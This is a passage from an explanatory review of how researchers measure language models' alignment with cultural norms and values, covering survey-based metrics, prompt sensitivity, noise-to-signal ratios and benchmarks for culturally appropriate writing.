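Many social problems have no single expected response. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen et al., 2026) presents 3,023 dilemmas collected from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one dilemma, a listener's partner keeps meeting his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. The researchers used a language model to extract each action the panel recommended or advised against, about eight per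 dilemma. They did the same for the tested models' advice, then had another language model match equivalent suggestions from the panel and the tested models.

Let $A$ be the number of matched suggestions on which both sides take the same position, and $C$ the number on which they disagree. If the model makes $n_m$ suggestions and the panel $n_p$, the two scores are

$$\text{stated agreement} = \frac{A}{n_m + n_p} \qquad \text{explicit agreement} = \frac{A}{A + C}$$

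Two identical lists get a stated agreement of only 0.5, because each shared suggestion counts once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. Explicit agreement ignores anything only one side mentioned, so a model that offers a single safe suggestion could score 100%. Kostiuk and colleagues average the two scores for an overall measure.

A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model agreed with the panels more than GPT-5 and the other tested models did. This may not reflect better knowledge of Danish norms, since sensible advice that people would give anywhere could match the panels just as well. Comparing the same advice with a panel from another country would help show whether the agreement is specific to Denmark. The guests may also have avoided unpopular opinions because they were speaking on national radio.

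### The same behaviour in 90 societies

To test a model on how norms differ between societies, researchers need judgements of the same behaviour from many societies. NormAd can't provide these because it has different stories for each country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 combinations of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, and 10 situations. Ratings ran from −2.5 to +2.5, so the survey can record that something is slightly inappropriate in one society and very inappropriate in another.

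Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated each society's average rating. For each item, Eriksson and colleagues compared the spread of these estimates across societies with the real spread. They also correlated the estimates with the real ratings to test whether a model could identify where people are stricter. The estimated spread was only 43–49% of the real one, an example of cultural flattening, in which a model gives nearly the same answer for groups that differ. The average correlations were also low, at 0.23–0.33, and correcting for sampling error raised them only to 0.26–0.40.

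Low correlation is the more serious problem. A forecaster who is unsure how societies differ should keep estimates close to the average. To minimise the squared error, the spread of the estimates should be

$$\sigma_{\text{estimate}} = r\,\sigma_{\text{survey}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation with the real ratings. With correlations of about 0.3, the best spread would be roughly 30% of the real one. The models' estimates already varied more than that, so exaggerating the differences further would make them less accurate unless the models also learned which societies were stricter.

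Models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when they consider the behavior vulgar. In a test of 16 societies, prompts in local languages raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12, a much smaller effect than Persian prompts had on taarof. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

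The survey samples were not nationally representative. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. This skew towards young students probably doesn't explain the weak results, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. A representative survey of everyday norms would still be a better reference.

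When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, the models' ratings were closest or second closest to those the models had given for the United States. They were not especially close to Americans' own survey ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity among the 90 societies.

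## How is agreement with a population's values measured, and how reliable is the result?

On a survey question such as whether a good democracy matters more than a strong economy, a model's answers can only be closer to one population's answers than to another's. Most researchers take the human answers from the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. Its interviewers ask a sample of people in each country the same questions in a local language. The latest wave (2017–2022) has 259 questions, and its samples include 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States.

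Researchers measure a model's agreement with a population's values in three main ways. These methods are still in use, though the models tested in the original studies are all out of date.

### Comparing the spread of answers

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 353 World Values Survey questions and 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They put each question to one Anthropic model and recorded the probability it gave to each option. For a country, they used the share of respondents who chose each option. The similarity between model $m$ and country $c$ is an average over $n$ questions:

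$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Bigl[1 - \text{JS}\bigl(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all.

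On the question about democracy and the economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. That answer came from 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians. If everyone else chose democracy, the formula gives these similarities for this one question:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Model and United States | 0.55 |
| Model and Turkey | 0.49 |
| Model and Russia | 0.22 |
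| United States and Russia | 0.63 |

The model is closer to the Americans than to the Russians, but the Americans and Russians are closer to each other than the model is to either. The model put nearly all its probability on one option, and no country's population answers that uniformly. A finding that a model is "most similar to the United States" therefore only ranks countries by similarity, and it can be true of a model that doesn't closely resemble any country.

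Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. This moved its answers closer to that country's on average, but sometimes overshot. When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model gave a 73.9% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Durmus and colleagues also warned that the surveys have limited construct validity for language models, because they were not designed for that use.

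*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses the same basic design. It compares answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with survey answers to 101 questions, in 13 combinations of country and language.

### Matching simulated people to real ones

A country's average doesn't show how its people differ. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked models to answer as particular survey respondents. They paired 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Each prompt gave the model one person's description, including their region, and one of 30 survey questions in English or Arabic. Each question had four phrasings. The model answered each phrasing five times, and the researchers used the most frequent of the five answers.

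The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The hard score is the percentage that exactly match the real person's answer. The soft score gives partial credit when a question has $K$ options in a natural order. If the person chose option $y$ and the model chose $\hat{y}$, the credit is

$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{K - 1}$$

If a respondent "strongly agrees" on a four-option question and the model "agrees", the hard score is 0 and the soft score is 0.67. Partial credit is reasonable for a near miss, but it inflates the scores of moderate answers. If people's answers were spread evenly over the four options, a model that always chose the second one would have a hard score of 25% and a soft score of 67%.

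The four models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, exactly matched 34% of the American answers and 27% of the Egyptian ones. GPT-3.5 matched more of the Egyptian answers in Arabic (29%) than in English (23%), while Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, did slightly worse in Arabic.

These percentages look low partly because of the study's design. AlKhamissi and colleagues left out any question on which the paired Egyptian and American agreed, so the score measures how well a model tells the two countries apart and is a poor measure of how often it agrees with Egyptians in general. Six traits also don't determine a person's opinions. Two women of the same age and class in Cairo may disagree about religion or work, so even a perfect model of Egyptian society would score well below 100%.

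### Placing a model on a map of values

The third method uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries according to people's answers to ten survey questions on topics such as trust, God, abortion, petitions and national pride. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the map from 393,536 sets of answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture the most variation between people.

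The first sum gives the horizontal axis. It runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its people's scores. To place a model, the researchers put the same ten questions to it, apply the same weights to its answers and measure the straight-line distance to each country:

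$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

When Tao and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer as "an average human being", its answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. When they prompted it to answer as someone born and living in a given country, its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43. Specifying the country brought its answers closer to those of 71% of the 107 countries and reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57.

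*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models' average distances from the countries were 2.2 to 3.2 units when no country was named and 1.0 to 2.0 units when one was named.

A single point is easy to read, but the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model plotted next to Finland could still disagree with most Finns on several of the ten questions.

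### When the layout of a question changes the answer

All these methods assume that a model has values stable enough to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this assumption on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, using 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA for which 15 countries had complete data.

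One test reversed the order of the answer options, so those for a question about the importance of religion might run from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way round. Another varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, so a model with settled views should give the same answer each time.

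Khan and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. One step on a four-option question is 0.33 on this scale, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would shift by as much as the typical difference between countries. The models often shifted by more than that.

No people answered the reversed questions, and the order of options can affect human answers too, so the test doesn't show that models are less stable than people. It does show that a researcher's choice of layout can determine which country a model appears to resemble.

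How a researcher gets answers from a model can matter just as much. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 World Values Survey questions. He measured the squared difference between a model's average answer and a country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over the questions. Between pairs of countries, the same measure was 0.009 for the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

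Libovický measured how much one of Mistral's models differed from the United States when it reasoned before answering. The difference was 0.022 when he sampled its replies at random and 0.188 when he took the most likely wording at each step. The first figure is similar to the difference between the United States and another Western country, while the second is much larger than the difference between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples, but most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten.

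The setting with the best averages had another fault. People's opinions on different questions are correlated, so someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations in the models and in human populations. Any two countries' patterns were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while Mistral's pattern was 1.62 from the American one. Mistral's answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's are, and a method that scores each question separately would miss this.

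### Do a few values predict the rest?

Researchers may describe a model as culturally Swedish because its answers on religion and abortion are close to those of Swedes. This assumes that closeness on some values predicts closeness on others. Khan and colleagues tested the assumption by having models answer the Values Survey Module as people from 65 countries. The 24-item questionnaire scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

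The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of those dimensions. They compared each new grouping with the original using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. With one or two dimensions, agreement was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 only when the set contained most of the dimensions, which is partly to be expected because such a set overlaps heavily with the full six.

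In the human data too, a country's individualism does little to predict its other scores, so the result is evidence against extrapolation in general, not of a special defect in models. The model results are also confounded because each model answered for only 13 of the countries. Some apparent differences between countries may therefore be differences between models.

### Can a prompt make a model answer like a given population?

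For the steering test, Khan and colleagues told each model to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from one of the 15 countries. They used a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, and also had a program search for a better one, using half of the questions and the human answers to them. They then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries. A ratio below 1 would mean the models resembled the populations more than the populations resembled one another.

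The ratio was 6.14 with the first prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. A scoring problem may have inflated the first figure, because six times the baseline of 0.114 is about 0.7 of the width of the scale, which is further from the human averages than random answers would usually fall. The second figure is more believable. Even the best single model had a ratio of 1.38 with the optimised prompt, so a neighbouring country's answers would have been a better guide to a population than the model's imitation of it.

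Part of that gap arises because a country's average can fall between two options, while a model has to pick one. This rounding makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but it is too small to explain the whole gap.

### A simulated hiring decision

Khan and colleagues also looked for values in a task that doesn't mention them. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs, each in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of the six dimensions. The models then rated how much they preferred one letter to the other, or how likely they were to choose each candidate.

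The researchers varied four features of the task: whether the model compared the letters or rated them separately, how many points the rating scale had, which role the prompt gave the model, and whether it had to explain its rating. The table shows how much each one changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

| Contrast between letters | Compare or rate separately | Length of scale | Role | Explanation |
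|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism / collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence / restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term / short-term outlook | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity / femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| High / low power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| High / low avoidance of uncertainty | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

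The columns use different formulas, so they can be compared only roughly. Changing the length of the scale had little effect, but asking for an explanation had some very large effects, especially on preferences between a long-term and a short-term outlook.

The effect of role is less clearly a sign of instability. Khan and colleagues expected a hiring manager, a career coach and a job applicant to judge a letter alike, but only the hiring manager's prompt described the organisation as "focused on improvement and progress". Preferring a long-term outlook is a sensible response to that phrase, and role had its largest effect on this contrast.

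A developer who wants to know how a hiring tool will behave should therefore test it with the exact role, scale and instructions it will use. The experiment gives little reason to trust a general statement such as "this model prefers individualists".

### Allowing indifference

Khan and colleagues also examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. In the original study, the model had to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or in another. Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option had produced the result.

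GPT-4o was asked about every pairing of 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale from strong preference for one person to strong preference for the other, the model again favoured some nationalities. When a fifth option, "no preference", was added, the model chose it every time, so all 11 countries had identical scores.

Khan and colleagues conclude that forcing the model to choose created much of its apparent bias. But the neutral answers don't prove that the model is impartial. Training may have taught it to decline such comparisons whenever it can, and a weak leaning could still affect decisions that offer no neutral option, such as ranking aid requests. Forced choices can reveal such a leaning, which a neutral option may hide.

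### The noise-to-signal ratio

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tried to measure how much instability affects the map. They asked 12 models the map's ten questions, from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered one prompt ten times, to show how much answers varied by chance. It also answered 30 versions of the prompt, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen") with a neutral, friendly or combative tone.

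For model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio is the standard deviation over repeated runs plus the standard deviation over prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

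Mistral-7B's rating of the importance of God, from 1 to 10, had a standard deviation of 2.26 over repeated runs and 3.74 over prompts. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.90, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2.26 + 3.74}{1.90} \approx 3.16$$

Three of the 120 combinations had no ratio because of refusals, and 49 of the other 117 (42%) had a ratio above 1. Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6's exceeded 1 on one question, but its ratios are probably too low because the researchers ran it at settings that gave the same answer every time.

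Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, but moved Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, by only 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad compare the larger figure to the distance between actual countries. Their units are not quite the same as those of Tao and colleagues, because they fitted their map to the averages of 88 countries, while Tao and colleagues used individual people's answers. Averages vary less than individual answers, so an extreme answer from a model lands further out on Nguyen and Ahmad's map. That would help explain why GPT-4o-mini has a horizontal position of 6.05.

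Llama 3.1 8B refused to say how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is in all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic, refused the question about national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Excluding such models can distort a comparison, because the questions that models refuse often separate countries most clearly. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also affect the result. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the typical ratio for that question was 1.45 instead of 0.95.

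### What the ratio can and cannot show

The denominator measures how much the models differ from one another, although Nguyen and Ahmad call it the "cultural signal". The ratio can therefore be high because a model's answers are unstable or because the models largely agree.

In their own data, Qwen2.5-3B's answers about homosexuality had a total noise of 2.02 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4o's answers about abortion had 2.01. The noise is nearly the same, but the first passes with a ratio of 0.94 and the second fails with 1.38, because the models disagreed more about homosexuality (a spread of 2.16) than about abortion (1.46).

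Suppose, as an extreme case, that every model's answer to a question falls between 8.8 and 9.2, with a spread of 0.1, and that each model's noise is 0.3. The ratio of noise to spread is then 3. If national averages for the same question range from 2 to 9, the models' shared position near the top of that range is still both well measured and important. Nguyen and Ahmad advise researchers to leave out questions with a ratio above 1 when they interpret a model's culture. That rule would discard this question, even though it may be the best evidence of a bias that all the models share.

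The claim determines what a model's noise should be compared with. If the claim is that one model is more secular than another, the noise should be small relative to the difference between the models. If the claim is that a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan, the noise should be small relative to the difference between those countries, and other models are irrelevant.

The count of 49 also depends on adding the two kinds of noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so they are usually combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. Nguyen and Ahmad mention this option but use the simple sum as an upper bound. With the usual formula, their published figures put about 37 of the 117 combinations above 1. That is roughly a third, so the problem is smaller but still serious.

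Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that a low ratio doesn't make an answer meaningful either. Qwen2.5-3B had no ratio above 1 and its answers hardly changed with tone, but its position was so far towards the secular end that it fell outside the part of the map they show.

### The finding that survives

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place with neutral prompts fell in the self-expressive half of the map. They came from American, European and Chinese developers and ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems. The friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction on average. Eren and colleagues' five open-weight models also fell in the self-expressive half, as did earlier versions of GPT in Tao and colleagues' study.

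People who use these surveys can fairly say that the unstable coordinates don't undermine the finding that models as a group lean towards self-expression. An error of one or two units invalidates the claim that a model is more Dutch than Swedish, but it matters much less for this broader finding.

The ten models also don't share one "Western" position. They were spread widely on the vertical axis, with six on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Their results are not independent, because the models learn from overlapping text and all answered in English. Developers also train models to sound tolerant, which would push their answers towards self-expression whatever culture their training text came from.

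Models' lean towards secular and self-expressive values also appears outside surveys. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examined 21 models' ordinary responses to prompts and found that they predominantly expressed these values in most languages, while people within each country varied widely in what they preferred. In Hindi, however, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

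Some models also give very stable survey answers. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) studied JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option and never writes text. They collected 288,000 answers to the Values Survey Module, using matched Saudi and American personas in English and Arabic. The answers had a reliability of 0.997 out of 1, and the difference between the Saudi and American personas had the same direction under all eight wordings of the request.

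In English, JEV's answers covered 87% of the distance between the real Saudi and American scores, measured along the line between them, compared with 62% in Arabic. But JEV reversed the two countries' difference in long-term orientation, which was the main reason its overall error was about 60% as large as the real difference. Repeating the survey would give the same wrong answer each time.

### Do survey answers predict what a model does?

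Most users ask a chatbot to draft a letter or help with a family problem, never how justifiable divorce is, so a survey score is useful to them only if it helps predict how the model handles such requests. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to values surveys correlate with some real-world behaviour, but warn against assuming the same of models.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models how far they endorsed various values, then had them choose between actions based on those values. The models' stated values matched their chosen actions poorly, and the size of the gap varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

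*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging about the survey questions themselves. It turns them into dilemmas with two options. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a decision about workplace policy. To check that the dilemmas track human responses, the researchers tested whether direct survey answers predicted the choices, and found that they did so significantly for most of the values. But picking one of two actions is still much like answering a survey, and a model that passes this test might express other values when it writes freely.

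Even for people, a general values questionnaire is a weak predictor of which values matter to them in a particular situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore complete a standard values questionnaire, then rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations, such as a conflict between family duty and a personal plan. When a person ranked two values differently in a situation, the questionnaire predicted their order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

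This figure may understate the link, because a language model matched the values that participants selected to the questionnaire's categories, and any mistakes would weaken the prediction. A small effect for individuals can also become clearer in the average of a large group. Still, participants' priorities changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153) but much less on choices about their own lives (0.115 against 0.361), so no single profile could reproduce both rankings.

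Yao and colleagues also asked people to report their own values separately from those they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, and the models' simulations of each community were generally closer to the perceived expectations. A model might therefore describe those expectations quite well and still misjudge what a society's members want for themselves. A survey that asks a model to answer as "a typical person" from a country doesn't separate the two, although the difference may matter a great deal to a user who asks for advice about caring for a parent.

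## How can culturally appropriate writing be tested?

In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather. A chatbot may be able to state this custom but still not follow it when a user asks for an email to a director. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that culture shapes ordinary tasks that most benchmarks treat as neutral, and they object to testing models mainly with trivia. A Korean reply that begins with a casual "Good question!" can be accurate and grammatical but still sound awkward because it follows English conversational habits.

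Zhou and colleagues, who prefer to call the goal localisation, add that people create culture as they talk to one another, so a list of facts captures only part of it. Researchers often extract such lists from what people say about a group in online discussions. The lists therefore include facts that people find worth mentioning, such as "Midwesterners say 'pop' for soda", but miss habits that nobody mentions.

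Fixed questions still have advantages over free writing. Anyone can inspect the answer key, rerun the test and compare two models on the same items. Critics could find BLEnD's question about Thanksgiving in China because they could read the questions. An email has no answer key, so the researcher needs a grader, whose mistakes affect the score. Good writing also requires knowledge, and Oh and colleagues accept that cultural facts matter. Fixed questions can detect missing facts, but a writing task is needed to test whether a model uses the facts it has.

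Models don't always apply their cultural knowledge when they write, as *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found. One way to detect this is to test the same situation as both a multiple-choice question and an open-ended one, as *The Culture Within* (2026) does with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one scenario, a host receives a gift, and the model chooses between setting it aside to open later and opening it right away. If the model correctly chooses to set the gift aside but then writes in its open-ended response that the host should open it at once, it has the knowledge but isn't applying it.

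### Counting the countries in an answer

The simplest measure of a free answer is which country it is about. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions that name no country, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. GPT-4o mini then listed up to five countries that each answer mentioned or clearly implied.

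Models mostly chose a country where the question's language is official. These countries accounted for 43% of the results for Cohere's Command R and 78% for GPT-4o mini. Excluding these countries, five models named Japan most often and two named the United States. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Japan and the United States 1,493 times each.

The preference for Japan varied greatly by language. The counts below combine all eight models, for a total of 10,560 answers in each language.

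| Language of the question | Countries where it is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | 2,028 |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 |
| Amharic | 77% | 43 | 106 |
| Hausa | 51% | 30 | 99 |

In English, models named Japan more often than the United States, even though English is an official or main language in dozens of countries. The word "obsessed" describes the models' answers in English much better than their answers in Swahili. Among the 23 languages other than Japanese, four (English, Chinese, Russian and Korean) produced more than half of the references to Japan, and models named the United States more often than Japan in 11.

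The instruction to choose a place also matters. A person who had to pick a country with interesting traditional dances might well pick a famous one, so the result doesn't show that a user who asks for a wedding speech will get a Japanese one. Other methods suggest other defaults. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) compared 22 countries and found that models given underspecified prompts defaulted overwhelmingly to English-speaking cultures. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* measured how often a model's answer to a subjective question changed when the user added "I am from" and a country. For two of its models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, adding the United States changed the answers most, which suggests that their defaults were not especially American. These results can all be correct, because choosing an example, filling in a missing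 setting and answering a subjective question are different tasks. I would be wary of any claim about a model's default culture without knowing which task was used to measure it.

The researchers also compared models before and after instruction training, the stage at which developers teach a model to answer requests. This part used only English questions. They measured how evenly a model spread its references over the $N$ countries it named, where $p_i$ is the share that went to country $i$:

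$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ is 1 when a model names every country equally often, and close to 0 when nearly all its references are to one country. It fell after instruction training in 11 of 12 pairs of models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it fell from 0.78 to 0.66, even though the number of places the model named rose from 109 to 174. Part of the fall comes from the formula, because a model that names more countries has a larger $N$ and so a lower $H$ for the same sum. Without the division by $\ln N$, references still became more concentrated in nine of the 12 pairs. In the OLMo models, for which an intermediate version exists, most of the change came with fine-tuning on sample replies.

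Fernandez de Landa and colleagues checked the automatic reader on 264 answers in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and it was correct about 98% of the time. Its accuracy in Amharic or Hausa is unknown.

### Linking dishes and festivals to a database

MAKIEval extends the counting to dishes, festivals and other cultural entities. It covers 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics. A model writes freely about daily life in a given place. A program then finds the cultural entities in the text and links each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database that stores an item's names in many languages under a single identifier. The English word "kimchi" and its Korean equivalent have the same entry, so a researcher can compare texts in different languages without translating them.

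MAKIEval's scores are based on the idea that people describing their own region go into detail, mention a wide range of things, include some that are specific to the place, and give a consistent picture whichever language they use. Each of these qualities has its own measure.

Suppose a model writes about Korean street food. In English it mentions spicy rice cakes, fish-shaped pastries and fried chicken. In Korean it mentions the rice cakes and pastries again, along with blood sausage and fish cakes. The two texts share two of the five foods, so a simple measure of consistency would give

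$$\frac{|E \cap K|}{|E \cup K|} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\%$$

where $E$ and $K$ are the sets of foods in the English and Korean texts. The Korean text also has more variety, and fried chicken is the item least specific to Korea.

This method needs no answer key, and it can expose a narrow repertoire, such as GPT-4 repeatedly answering BLEnD's food questions about West Java with *seblak*. But a count doesn't show whether the text is true, since "Bring cash in a *shūgi-bukuro*" and "never bring a *shūgi-bukuro*" contain the same entity. A model can also appear more varied by listing more dishes, and a local food without a database entry may not be counted. The Korean email with its remark about the weather might contain no cultural entity.

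### Grading against criteria from local experts

People who know the setting can specify what a good answer should contain. OpenAI took this approach with IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover ten areas such as food, law and literature. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria for what a reply should include or avoid, each worth points according to its importance. A model checks the reply against every criterion, and the score is the share of available points the reply earns.

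*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme for Arabic. Native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, whose nicknames come from their colours, red and green. The expert graded the answer from Meta's Muse Spark as follows.

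| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the "red" nickname for the 25,000 note | +10 | Failed |
| Gives the "green" nickname for the 10,000 note | +10 | Failed |
| Explains that the names come from the colours | +8 | Failed |
| Keeps to the two notes in the question | +5 | Failed |
| Uses natural Iraqi dialect | +4 | Failed |
| Gives the slang for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000 note | −6 | Present |
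| Gives the slang for 1,000 US dollars as a name for 10,000 dinars | −5 | Present |
| Gives the slang for 100 US dollars as a name for 100,000 dinars | −5 | Present |
| Invents a nickname for 50,000 dinars | −4 | Present |
| Attributes the names to inflation after 2003 | −4 | Present |
| Ends by asking for information nobody needs | −2 | Present |

The answer earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26, so its score was

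$$\frac{0 - 26}{37} \approx -70.3\%$$

Penalties make long answers risky. A reply in natural dialect that gave just the two nicknames would earn 29 points, or 78%. If it also invented a nickname for the 50,000 note and a history of inflation, it would lose eight points for the errors and five for straying from the question, and fall to 43%. These penalties seem reasonable for a factual question, since a reader can't tell which details are invented, but they would suit a wedding speech less well, because guests may want some elaboration.

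Natural dialect is worth only four of the 37 points, so an answer in stiff textbook Arabic could still score 89%. Experts could give style more weight, but they would first have to describe it clearly enough for a grader to recognise it.

IndQA's scores also need careful interpretation because OpenAI kept a question only if most of its strongest models at the time failed it. These models were GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. OpenAI warns that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage against those of other companies. It also warns against comparing scores across languages, because the questions differ. It plans to use the benchmark to track progress within one family of models.

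The selection affects that use too. OpenAI chose questions partly because older models failed them. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the older models' scores are artificially low, and a new model could appear to improve on GPT-4o even if it knew no more about India. Running GPT-4o again on the final set wouldn't solve this completely, because OpenAI also selected for GPT-4o's particular gaps in knowledge. Questions that weren't filtered by model performance would give a fairer comparison.

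### How closely do model graders match the experts?

Abdoli and colleagues compared model graders with native-speaker experts. The experts scored 302 answers from three models, and five models then graded the same answers against the same criteria without seeing the experts' scores. No model graded answers from a model made by the same developer.

For each grader, the researchers calculated the average size of the gap between its score and the expert's, and its bias, which is the average gap with the sign kept. A grader that scores one answer ten points too high and the next ten points too low has an average gap of ten points but a bias of zero. All the figures below are in percentage points, and a positive bias means that the grader was more lenient than the expert.

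| Grader | Average gap | Bias | Gap on cultural questions | Gap on linguistic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2 | −1.1 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6 | +3.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.4 | +6.1 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.4 | +6.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0 | +2.0 | 15.4 | 10.6 |

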